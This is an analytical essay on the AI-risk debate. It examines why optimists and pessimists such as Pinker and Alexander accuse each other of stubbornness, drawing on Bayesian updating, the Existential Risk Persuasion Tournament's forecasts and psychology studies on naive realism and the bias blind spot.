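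Alexander makes the accusation of stubbornness in answering one of Pinker's arguments. Pinker had argued that doomer scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to dull humans to smart humans to superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually, but knows of no good argument that it will do so just short of human ability.

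Alexander then went through Pinker's record, which by his account began with a skeptical forecast in 2019. In 2022 he and Pinker took part in a long argument about whether larger language models would get past GPT-3's mistakes. GPT-3 could fail to say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander expected later models to do better and says that Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly, and an OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker was skeptical again. Alexander wrote that standing by one's view can be admirable, but "at this point I feel like you're just being stubborn".

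Alexander sums up this record by writing that at each stage Pinker seemed to find it "implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it was already". That overstates the 2023 remark he quotes, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Someone can expect steady improvement and still doubt that it will be exponential, so Alexander has turned a doubt about speed into a doubt about any progress. The mistake matters less than his misreading of Cowen, because what Pinker actually said also looks poor in hindsight. Alexander makes that point by following the quote with a chart of AI's progress since 2023.

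The disagreement in 2022 was also partly about whether to focus on GPT-3's abilities or its blunders, both of which were real. Scott Aaronson, who was in the same email discussions, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker and some others were "more impressed by GPT-3's blunders", while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

Pinker exaggerates too. In the passage Alexander quotes, Pinker describes the doomers' scale of intelligence as ending in a superintelligence "consisting of perfect omniscience". Alexander's argument needs only an AI more intelligent than people, as he says himself. Humans learned to hunt mammoths without being omniscient. But Pinker's point about experiments holds without the exaggeration, since even a very intelligent machine might have to do slow work in the physical world to find out what it needed to know.

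Alexander had a better answer to the claim that intelligence isn't one quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, which Pinker himself has written about. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that are best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. This is a good reason to think that calling a machine "more intelligent" means something, though it doesn't show how much a machine could do with that intelligence.

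Pinker (2026) replied on 23 November in a Quillette essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI seems safe, brings cures and enormous wealth, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker writes that Alexander hasn't given dates for human extinction, but adds that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the most likely year in the scenario. A hurried reader would conclude that Alexander and his co-writers expected everyone to be dead by then. In the passage Pinker quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year for AI to catch up with people, and Pinker does mention that the writers' median estimates were later.

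The quarrel can make Alexander and Pinker seem further apart than they are. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in the novelist's voice, finds that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Their agreement is not complete, since the parody later has Alexander wanting a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails. Robbins declares Pinker the winner by two and a half points to one, and complains that the public sees only "a frightened man and a calm man". Pinker's calm might be stubbornness, but he could also have become calm by following the evidence.

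### What would make someone stubborn

People are stubborn if they change their probabilities less than the evidence warrants by their own standards. Those standards are how likely they would have expected the evidence to be if AI were dangerous, and how likely if it weren't. Being less impressed by the evidence than Alexander doesn't make someone stubborn.

Suppose two people agree that a piece of evidence is five times likelier if AI is dangerous than if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, tells them to multiply their odds of danger by five. A person who starts at 0.1% goes from odds of 1 to 999 to odds of 5 to 999, or about 0.5%. A person who starts at 20% goes from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 5 to 4, or about 56%. Both have updated correctly, but the second person now thinks AI is more likely to be dangerous than not, while the first seems to have ignored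 the evidence.

The same arithmetic works for good news, and for people who start out very worried:

| Starting probability of catastrophe | After evidence five times likelier if AI is dangerous | After evidence five times likelier if AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 21% | 1% |
| 20% | 56% | 5% |
| 95% | 99% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 99.98% | 99.5% |

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% would need five independent pieces of evidence this strong before thinking it more likely than not. Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99.9%, would need to lower his estimate by less than half a percentage point in response to equally strong evidence against catastrophe. Either starting estimate may be wrong, but that is a different mistake from ignoring new evidence.

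In practice people rarely agree that a piece of evidence is five times more likely if AI is dangerous. Whether progress in AI is evidence of danger at all depends on why someone wasn't worried before. The doubter's 1% risk came from a 2% chance that AI far surpasses humans and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does. If the doubter raises the 2% to 50% after a run of breakthroughs, the overall risk should rise from 1% to 25%. The enthusiast was already 95% sure that AI would surpass humans, and going up to 99% would raise the overall risk only from 0.95% to 0.99%.

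Pinker has used both the doubter's kind of argument and the enthusiast's. If he made the forecasts on Alexander's list as Alexander describes, they should make him less confident about the limits of AI. They hardly affect his older argument that being clever is different from wanting power, because that argument never depended on AI being weak.

Some people also resist because they distrust long arguments. Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, sets out four steps from a well-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, along with the probability he gave each of them:

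1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems capable enough to be dangerous: 65%.
2. If so, people will have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. If so, it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but look attractive anyway: 40%.
4. If so, some of these systems will seek power in ways that do a great deal of harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.

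Multiplied together, these come to about 14%. Someone who instead gave the steps 40%, 60%, 20% and 40% would end up slightly below 2% without dismissing any of them. They may listen to the whole argument, find no flaw in it and barely change their estimate. That's a respectable reaction if they are equally suspicious of long reassuring arguments, but it's inconsistent if they become suspicious only when the conclusion is alarming.

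A harder case is the person who keeps revising what would count as evidence. They say they'll worry when AI can do a certain task, and when AI does it, they decide that the task never required real intelligence. Doing this once can be a sign of learning. Many people once thought that playing chess well required something like a human mind, and they were right to drop the idea when a chess program turned out to be good at nothing else. But someone who replaces their standards after every result, always in the same direction, never technically breaks them. The only real defence is to ask them to write down their predictions in advance. This works on pessimists too. Barnett and colleagues accuse them of much the same habit in calling the case for doom unfalsifiable.

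### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 participants for predictions and offered them money to change one another's minds. According to Williams, 89 were superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 80 were experts on nuclear weapons, disease, AI and other dangers. Hadshar reverses these numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the main questions about AI, so Williams must be right.

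The participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts and their written reasons in teams. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, and it could never reward a correct forecast of extinction. It therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored higher the closer their predictions were. It also gave prizes for good written reasons. Participants thus had a financial motive both to understand the people they disagreed with and to persuade them.

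By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the institute defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. (Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalled 6% and 1% for extinction from AI when he talked to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Those were the tournament's figures for extinction from any cause.)

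The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, similarly found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think this makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. They would find it puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence about the distant future impartially.

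Their evidence for this explanation reflects worse on pessimists than on optimists. The participants most convinced of the risk from AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. The extreme forecasts are easier to excuse than the misjudgement of other people, because someone who expects a disaster only after AI becomes very powerful has no reason to predict anything strange for the next two years.

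Several participants blamed the format. In the comments on the announcement, one said they had waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten their own reasoning by the time it came. They had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, and their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation, but perhaps never in a comment thread. A third suspected that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness for both". About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the arguments must have been addressed to people who were no longer reading them.

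Participants on each side also thought that the other didn't know enough. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, who felt he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. Another participant complained in a comment there that people worried about AI had only a superficial knowledge of machine learning. If you think the person trying to persuade you knows too little, you can ignore them without being stubborn by your own standards, though you may be wrong about them. A later study by the same institute, with 22 people and much more discussion, also changed people's views very little, so the tournament's format can't be the whole explanation.

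Very small probabilities are hard to measure, so it is hard to tell whether someone has updated. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds (such as 1 in 10,000) instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording affected the tournament's participants less, since the experts had mostly considered the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is probably right. But if even a small part of the effect remained, a participant could seem to change their mind because of the wording, or could change it with little change in their estimate.

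A better clue comes from a survey after the tournament, in which the institute asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the economy just as much. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The experts' estimate rose much more in percentage points. But the superforecasters' odds rose by a factor of about 4.5 and the experts' by only about 3, partly because the experts already expected AGI.

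The superforecasters had therefore said roughly how much good evidence of AGI should change their estimates. Even if they became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, most would still put the risk near 1%. A pessimist who saw them at 1% after years of spectacular progress might think they had ignored that progress, when they had responded to it as they said they would.

### How the forecasts turned out

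By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The institute looked at how much probability each group had given to what actually happened on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils:

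| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of these results was two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. By the odds rule, each is therefore modest evidence that the experts better understood where AI was going. But multiplying the four ratios together would be a mistake, because the results aren't independent. If language models improve faster than people expect, their scores on all of these tests are likely to be surprising.

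The experts did no better overall. On all the resolved questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. One reason may be that experts tended to expect rapid change of every kind, which was right for AI but wrong for green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

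The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes this as overall parity between the groups. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend. More importantly, the correlation between people's accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk was close to zero, so these results hardly help anyone decide whether to trust the 0.38% or the 3%.

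The forecasts are also weak evidence of stubbornness. The forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The report shows that superforecasters were wrong about AI progress, but people can be badly wrong and still change their minds quickly. To test for stubbornness, someone would have to ask the same people the same questions again and compare how their answers changed with what they had said would change their minds.

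Superforecasters gave low estimates of the danger, but they didn't want to ignore it. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share of both. The institute also asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were spending anything on these threats, and superforecasters ended up putting AI second, behind nuclear war.

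### Who has changed their mind

Some people have become more worried. Timothy Gowers, who has a Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics), describes his own case in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He had always worried more about climate change than about AI. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky about extinction, but it was never published. He suspects this was because he had offered little beyond beginner's objections, such as the argument that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody.

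Gowers calls these "layer-1 arguments", the ones that occur to people when they first consider a subject. Layer 2 is the usual replies to them, and layer 3 is the replies to those. He finds it disheartening when climate change deniers repeat a layer-1 argument whose answer is easy to find, and he decided that he had been doing something similar about AI. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal himself, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers agreed and made himself read about the subject. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and thought it was better than he had expected. He now takes the risk more seriously but stresses that he hasn't reached a settled view.

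Gowers also says it took him so long because part of him was resisting. If he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he would feel obliged to do something about it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. This doesn't quite fit the definition of stubbornness as underreacting to evidence, because he had avoided the arguments more than underreacted to them. His account gives the pessimists' complaint some support, but it describes one person's motives, and people presumably avoid reassuring arguments too, especially if they have built a career on alarming ones.

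The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about how soon AI will become powerful, rather than how dangerous it will be. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason. This was a large, quick update based on the same sort of evidence that Alexander accuses Pinker of ignoring. But someone could accept Patel's whole forecast and remain an optimist about AI risk, as Andreessen presumably would.

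The writer Richard Hanania seems to have moved the other way. He interviewed the economist Robin Hanson, another optimist, and soon afterwards published an email discussion with Pinker, *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, in which he wrote that these conversations had "shifted my views quite a bit". He acknowledged that he happened to know two of the smartest "anti-doomers" alive before he started looking into the question, and that they were generous with their time. If his friends had been Yudkowsky and Soares, he might have shifted towards pessimism. Similarly, Gowers got his copy of their book from a mathematician who had turned to AI safety and happened to sit next to him at a conference dinner.

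Stories like these show that people on both sides can change their minds, but we can't use them to estimate how many do. People who change their minds about whether humanity will survive are more likely to write about it than people who look into the question and keep their original view.

Good evidence that pessimists change their minds more readily than optimists is hard to find. In the tournament, they changed their views as little as everyone else. Yudkowsky's best-known changes of mind made him more worried. Pessimists have also had fewer occasions to back down, because the most striking surprises since 2022 have involved AI doing more than people expected. Most pessimists expected AI to become very capable, so they could take each new result as confirmation. They deserve credit for that forecast, but it doesn't show whether good news would make them less worried.

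Some of the news has been good, such as how easily companies got language models to follow instructions and mostly behave well. A pessimist who had expected this to be very difficult should have become somewhat less worried. How much less depends on how much they think we can learn from today's models about much more capable ones. Many think we can learn very little, and they might be right. But pessimists who think this should be just as slow to become more worried when today's models misbehave.

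Alexander himself may have lowered his estimate a little. Pinker writes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, but the two figures come from different posts. The higher is his 33% from 2023, and Pinker takes the lower from Alexander's 2026 post *My AI Opinions*. If Alexander was answering the same question both times, he halved his odds from 1:2 to 1:4 during three years of very rapid AI progress. That remains uncertain because Robbins gives his estimate as 25 to 30% in November 2026.

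## Why each side misreads the other

In the forecasting tournament, optimists and pessimists were about equally reluctant to change their minds, yet people in this dispute nearly always think the other side is the stubborn one. Psychologists have studied similar habits for decades. Most of the relevant experiments concern politics or ethnic conflict and none concerns AI, so applying them here is an inference. Other explanations come from the AI dispute itself and from who talks to whom.

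### Naive realism and false polarisation

People often assume that they see the world as it is, a tendency psychologists call naive realism. When someone disagrees with them, they may suppose that the person hasn't heard the facts. If the person has, they may conclude that the person is unreasonable, or biased by ideology or self-interest. AI-risk optimists and pessimists explain each other's views in much the same way.

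If other people's opinions come from ideology, they ought to follow that ideology on every detail. Naive realists should therefore exaggerate how far apart two sides are, an error known as false polarisation. Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995), in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, tested this on Stanford students. They used a notorious case from 1986, in which a young Black man, Michael Griffith, was running from a group of white pursuers in New York when a passing car killed him. The participants were 23 liberals, 20 conservatives and 16 students in the political middle. They read a summary of the case and rated statements about it, such as whether the pursuers had deliberately chased Griffith into the traffic. They also guessed how the liberals and conservatives in the study would answer. On the resulting scale, 100 is as hostile as possible to the pursuers and 0 is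 as hostile as possible to Griffith:

| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average | 63 | 54 | 9 |
| Liberals' guess | 69 | 32 | 37 |
| Conservatives' guess | 73 | 37 | 36 |
| Neutral students' guess | 74 | 33 | 41 |

Every group expected the average conservative to be more lenient towards the pursuers than any of the 20 conservatives actually was. The conservatives were wrong about their own side too, and the neutral students were no more accurate than anyone else. Robinson and colleagues concluded that the error comes from beliefs everybody shares about partisans, rather than from being partisan. If the same is true of AI, journalists who belong to neither camp will also exaggerate the camps' views, and might be expected to write guides to "doomers and boosters".

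People don't always exaggerate how much the two sides differ. In a companion study on abortion, 57% of strongly pro-life students and 12% of strongly pro-choice ones thought that families would adopt most unwanted babies if the law restricted abortion, a slightly larger gap than either side had guessed. The samples were also small, and the researchers relied on students' self-reports.

The AI Impacts survey suggests that optimists and pessimists disagree less about AI than those labels imply, since many net optimists also saw some chance of disaster. But the most worried participants in the tournament seem to have made the opposite mistake, overestimating how much other people agreed with them. Both mistakes could be real, since someone can imagine that most people share their fears and still have a very low opinion of those who don't.

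### Bias as something other people have

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight biases to people and asked how prone they and others were to each. One was the habit of taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, 24 Stanford students rated themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. The gap might have reflected snobbery towards the average American, so another 30 students compared themselves with their own classmates. The gap shrank but remained, at 5.05 against 5.85. Travellers waiting at San Francisco airport also thought they were less biased than the other travellers.

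In a follow-up, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70–80% of people do this, and said how they thought they would score on the most objective measures available. Only 19 of the 79 admitted that they had rated themselves too highly. Most of the others stood by their ratings, and some thought they had been too modest.

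Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the original experiments with 969 people after publishing their plans. They found a large blind spot again, of about one standard deviation. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an online record of attempts to repeat the study, classes the outcome as mixed because people also claimed to have fewer everyday shortcomings than others. Pronin and colleagues hadn't found this for faults that people can easily notice in themselves, such as procrastination, so they had argued that people overlook their biases partly because they can't see them at work. The newer result suggests that vanity matters more than they thought, though the gap for biases was still about three times as large as the gap for shortcomings.

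The blind spot would help explain why people in the AI dispute treat money as corrupting mainly when the other side receives it. One commenter thought the founders of Mechanize were too financially motivated to trust, and the person who brought up salaries at MIRI was an admirer of the founders' essay.

Studying bias may not protect people much against it. Members of LessWrong have discussed cognitive biases for years, but someone who knows many biases can easily use them to explain why other people are wrong. Reading about the problem can still have some effect. Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist* describes experiments in which Europeans who read a passage about naive realism reported more acceptance of Moroccan immigrants' cultural differences than a control group did. Perhaps people find it easier to become more generous to others than to become more suspicious of themselves.

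### Good motives for us, bad ones for them

People are also unequal in the motives they assign. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked people how far love of their own group and hatred of their opponents drove each side in a conflict. The average ratings are comparable only within a row:

| Who answered | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
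|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 American Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups thought that love mattered more than hatred on their own side and that hatred mattered more on the other, although the Palestinians rated the two almost equally for themselves. In a further sample of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more strongly to hatred were less willing to negotiate, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

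Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to describe this pattern as a tendency rather than a mistake, since a group might really be acting out of hatred. Their last experiment comes closer to testing whether people believe what they say. They asked 331 Democrats and Republicans about the other party and offered some of them money for accurate answers. Participants who weren't offered money rated the other party's hate (5.27) above its love (3.89), while those who were offered money rated its love (4.70) above its hate (4.35). So people could give a kinder account of their opponents when they had a reason to try, though that account wasn't necessarily true. Participants may have guessed that the researchers would compare their answers with what the other party said about itself, and few parties would say that they are motivated by hatred.

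In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) report that nobody had replicated the finding before them. They found the same pattern, with a large effect, in two samples of more than 600 American partisans. People who felt more threatened by the other party also judged its motives more harshly, but they didn't judge their own party's motives any more kindly. Hughes and Stewart hadn't preregistered the studies, and a correlation can't show whether feeling threatened makes people judge more harshly or the reverse.

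Hardly anyone accuses AI-risk optimists of hatred, so the comparison with the AI dispute is a loose one. The equivalent belief would be "we want to save lives, and they want money or power". If feeling threatened makes people judge their opponents' motives less fairly, fair judgement will be hard in this dispute, because pessimists think their opponents might get everyone killed and accelerationists think theirs would stop AI from saving lives.

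In *AI Risks*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) divide the debate into three factions and recommend decoding each faction's motives from its language. They connect some of the "doomsayers" with effective altruism and with the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and write that some people who talk about national security simply want money. But they write that they agree with the reformers, who work on present harms, and describe them as "often motivated by insight" into what it's like to suffer from a biased algorithm.

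Schneier and Sanders could be right about everyone's motives, and they concede that the doomsayers mean what they say and that some of the security concerns are genuine. But Medo, the first reader to comment, noticed that their essay brings in Elon Musk's views on voting and Mars, which have nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. Medo thought this looked like an attempt to discredit the concern by association, but found many of the essay's other points spot-on.

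### No agreed text

Some misreadings can be explained without psychology. Barnett and colleagues complained that pessimists have no standard statement of their case, and optimists don't have one either. A critic of the optimists can answer Andreessen's manifesto, Pinker's chapter, the Mechanize essay or the researchers AI Impacts interviewed, and will find a different argument in each. Critics have to choose which argument to answer, and they can choose badly without being dishonest.

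Reading everything about AI risk takes a very long time. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) says he set aside a few weeks to work out what he thought about the risk, but it took several months of reading, thinking and talking to people. Most people who comment on the subject can't spend that long on it.

The arguments also go out of date. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who used to move among committed pessimists, explained his doubts about their confidence in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He admits that he is largely reacting to a worldview he met between 2016 and 2019, which possibly nobody holds any more. Readers of Schneier and Sanders disagreed about what the current case for doom was. One assumed that it depended on AI improving itself very suddenly, and thought events had already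 refuted it. Medo was worried because many people now expected human-level AI within ten years.

The lack of an agreed text explains some of these misreadings, but not all of them. Barnett and colleagues were mostly fair to the book they were answering. Their main mistake was to treat it as the view of a whole field, which an agreed text would have prevented. But Alexander was responding to a specific essay by Cowen and still attributed to it a conclusion that Cowen hadn't written.

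### Who has to prove what

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that being conservative means different things in different jobs. Someone cautiously forecasting a toll bridge's revenue assumes that half the expected number of vehicles will cross. A cautious engineer designing the same bridge assumes that ten times the expected number will, most of them fifteen-ton lorries.

AI-risk optimists often see extinction as an extraordinary outcome, so they assume AI won't cause it unless they see good evidence that it will. Pessimists want evidence that AI is safe before it is built, just as an engineer wants evidence that a bridge will hold before anyone drives across. Some pessimists compare AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species, and think optimists should have to explain why that would turn out well.

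Suppose someone knows so little about AI that they give every uncertain step a probability of 50%, assuming the earlier steps have happened. If a catastrophe requires four steps, its probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If survival requires four steps instead, its probability is about 6%, and the probability of catastrophe is about 94%. The person is equally ignorant in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which outcome is assumed to require all four steps.

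Pessimists commonly argue that there are many separate routes to disaster, so many things must go right for humanity to survive. Sempere leans the other way, because AI would first have to cause a great catastrophe and then turn it into extinction. He also felt social pressure to accept Soares's argument that step-by-step estimates like Carlsmith's are biased towards low numbers. He thought it better to give some weight to the possibility that Soares is right and some to the possibility that the risk really does depend on several things happening.

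This difference makes each side seem to the other to have no argument. A pessimist asks why AI will be safe, and the optimist replies, "Why wouldn't it be?" The pessimist concludes that the optimist is relying on blind faith. Alexander may have misread Cowen this way, since he was looking for a proof of safety that Cowen didn't think he had to give. When an optimist asks for evidence of danger, the pessimist replies that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. To the optimist, that is a lack of evidence, and treating it as alarming makes the pessimist's theory look unfalsifiable.

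People can get past this sort of confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. Each group could summarise the other's arguments but they still disagreed, so the misreading seems easier to correct than the disagreement itself.

### How far to trust a long argument

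People also differ in how much they trust chains of abstract reasoning. Sempere illustrates his own distrust with the standard argument for a land value tax, which is that taxing the value of land doesn't distort anyone's decisions because nobody can make more land or less of it. Many people find this convincing, but someone has to measure what the land is worth, and that step might introduce inefficiency. The argument about AI relies on concepts like intelligence and goals, and Sempere thinks such concepts become unreliable when people use them to predict events decades away.

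He therefore separates the probability that an argument yields from the probability that someone should believe after allowing for the argument being wrong. Suppose an argument implies an 80% chance of catastrophe, and that three people would each put the chance at 5% if the argument turned out to be no good. They differ only in how likely they think it is that the argument is roughly right:

- At 90%, the overall risk is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5%, or 72.5%.
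- At 50%, it is 42.5%.
- At 20%, it is 20%.

None of the three has found a flaw in the argument, but the first will probably think the third is evasive, and the third may wonder whether the first's belief is religious. Sempere suspects that some of the most committed pessimists don't make the adjustment at all.

Some scientists distrust such arguments so much that they may not have a probability of extinction in mind. They'll put a number on a survey, but it needn't describe a belief that affects anything else they do. Pessimists who see that many researchers gave the risk at least 10% then wonder how those researchers can carry on working as usual. This looks like recklessness or hypocrisy, but the researchers may not be acting against anything they believe.

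### The posts that reach the other side

Most people learn about their opponents through what their own side shares. People have little reason to share a post whose author estimates the risk at 4% and admits they could be wrong. They are much more likely to share one that calls anyone who buys a graphics card a murderer, especially if they want to show what the pessimists are like.

Suppose that 1,000 pessimists each write one post and ten of the posts are ridiculous. If optimists see each ridiculous post 100 times as often as each sensible one, slightly more than half of what they see will be ridiculous. They could describe what they see accurately and still be badly wrong about pessimists, 99% of whom wrote something sensible. Pessimists would misjudge optimists in the same way if they saw a few posts sneering at the idea that any machine could be dangerous far more often than the sensible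 ones.

The figure of 100 is made up, and it's hard to find measurements of how posts about AI risk spread. Coxon's resignation showed that organised groups can add to the hostility, but the process works without them as long as people share what amuses or infuriates them.

Research on American politics suggests that people overestimate their opponents' contempt. Landry, Schooler and colleagues, in *Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta-perceptions*, found that partisans greatly exaggerate how much the other party sees them as less than human. Correcting the exaggeration made them less inclined to dehumanise the other party. If something similar is true of the AI debate, some of the contempt on each side is a reaction to contempt that hardly anyone on the other side feels.

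### Who stays to argue

Sempere worries mainly about which arguments people get to hear. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous. No community has put the same effort into the case against, because people who find the idea silly work on other things. A fellow forecaster compared this to Christian apologetics. Apologists can answer all the common objections, often with answers their critics haven't heard, partly because far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on refuting it.

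Sempere had heard keen pessimists remark that each newcomer rejects the case for their own particular reason and has to be persuaded individually. He thinks this reveals a problem. In each conversation, one person raises one objection to someone who has an answer ready, and the objection fails. Nobody weighs all the objections together against all the arguments. After a hundred such conversations, pessimists can sincerely believe that their opponents have no better objections.

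Sempere also thinks that communities apply social pressure, and cites as a sign of this that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI. He had taken part in a rationality camp for teenagers and was disturbed by how receptive people became to strange ideas, true or false, away from their normal lives. He quotes a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran the camp until 2019, who claimed that its workshops had a usually hidden aim of making people frightened of AI in a particular way. That is one disillusioned person's account, and Sempere doesn't expect his own experience of the camp to generalise.

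A pessimist could reply that people have been arguing about AI risk for more than two decades, so an important objection would probably have turned up by now. Moving to the Bay Area might also give people the time and company they need to take a strange idea seriously. The argument from selection proves less than it seems to, because defenders of evolution, who are right, also have long lists of answers to common objections. Sempere accepts this. He isn't an AI-risk optimist, since he puts the chance of doom at around 10%, and he is criticizing people who put it at 80% or more.

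An equally candid account of how optimists select for belief inside AI companies is hard to find. *Facing AI extinction* probably comes closest, in explaining why its writer's colleagues were calm, but it covers a whole research field. Its writer was also worried about AI, much as Sempere already doubted high estimates of AI risk when he described the pessimists.

The mechanism should still work in companies. If worried people avoid or leave jobs building AI, those who stay will hear the pessimists' case mostly from former colleagues and critics. But Sempere notes that staff may already have absorbed the safety community's concerns. Companies could ask staff for their risk estimates when they join, each year, and when they leave. This would show whether companies change people's minds or just lose the ones who disagree.

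### Could the portrayals simply be true?

Each side may keep describing the other as ignorant, stubborn and self-interested because the description is partly true. None of the psychological studies rules this out. In Robinson and colleagues' study, the conservatives did judge the pursuers more leniently than the liberals did. Participants correctly predicted the direction of this difference but guessed that it was about four times as large as it was.

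Much of what each side says about the other seems true in this limited way, but it is often true of both. Field found gaps in knowledge on each side, neither side changed its views much in the tournament, and plenty of people on both sides earn their living from their opinion of AI. A trait both sides share is no reason to think worse of one of them, and the bias blind spot would lead people to notice it only in their opponents.

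A better test would ask optimists and pessimists to guess checkable facts about each other. Optimists could guess what share of AI safety researchers put the risk above 50%, and pessimists could guess what share of sceptical researchers can explain why an AI might resist being switched off. The guesses should be too high about as often as too low if the portrayals come from honest observation, but most should miss in the unflattering direction if they come from bias. Both sides should also answer the same questions about themselves. Agreement from neutral observers wouldn't settle the matter, since Robinson and colleagues' neutral students were as wrong as the partisans.

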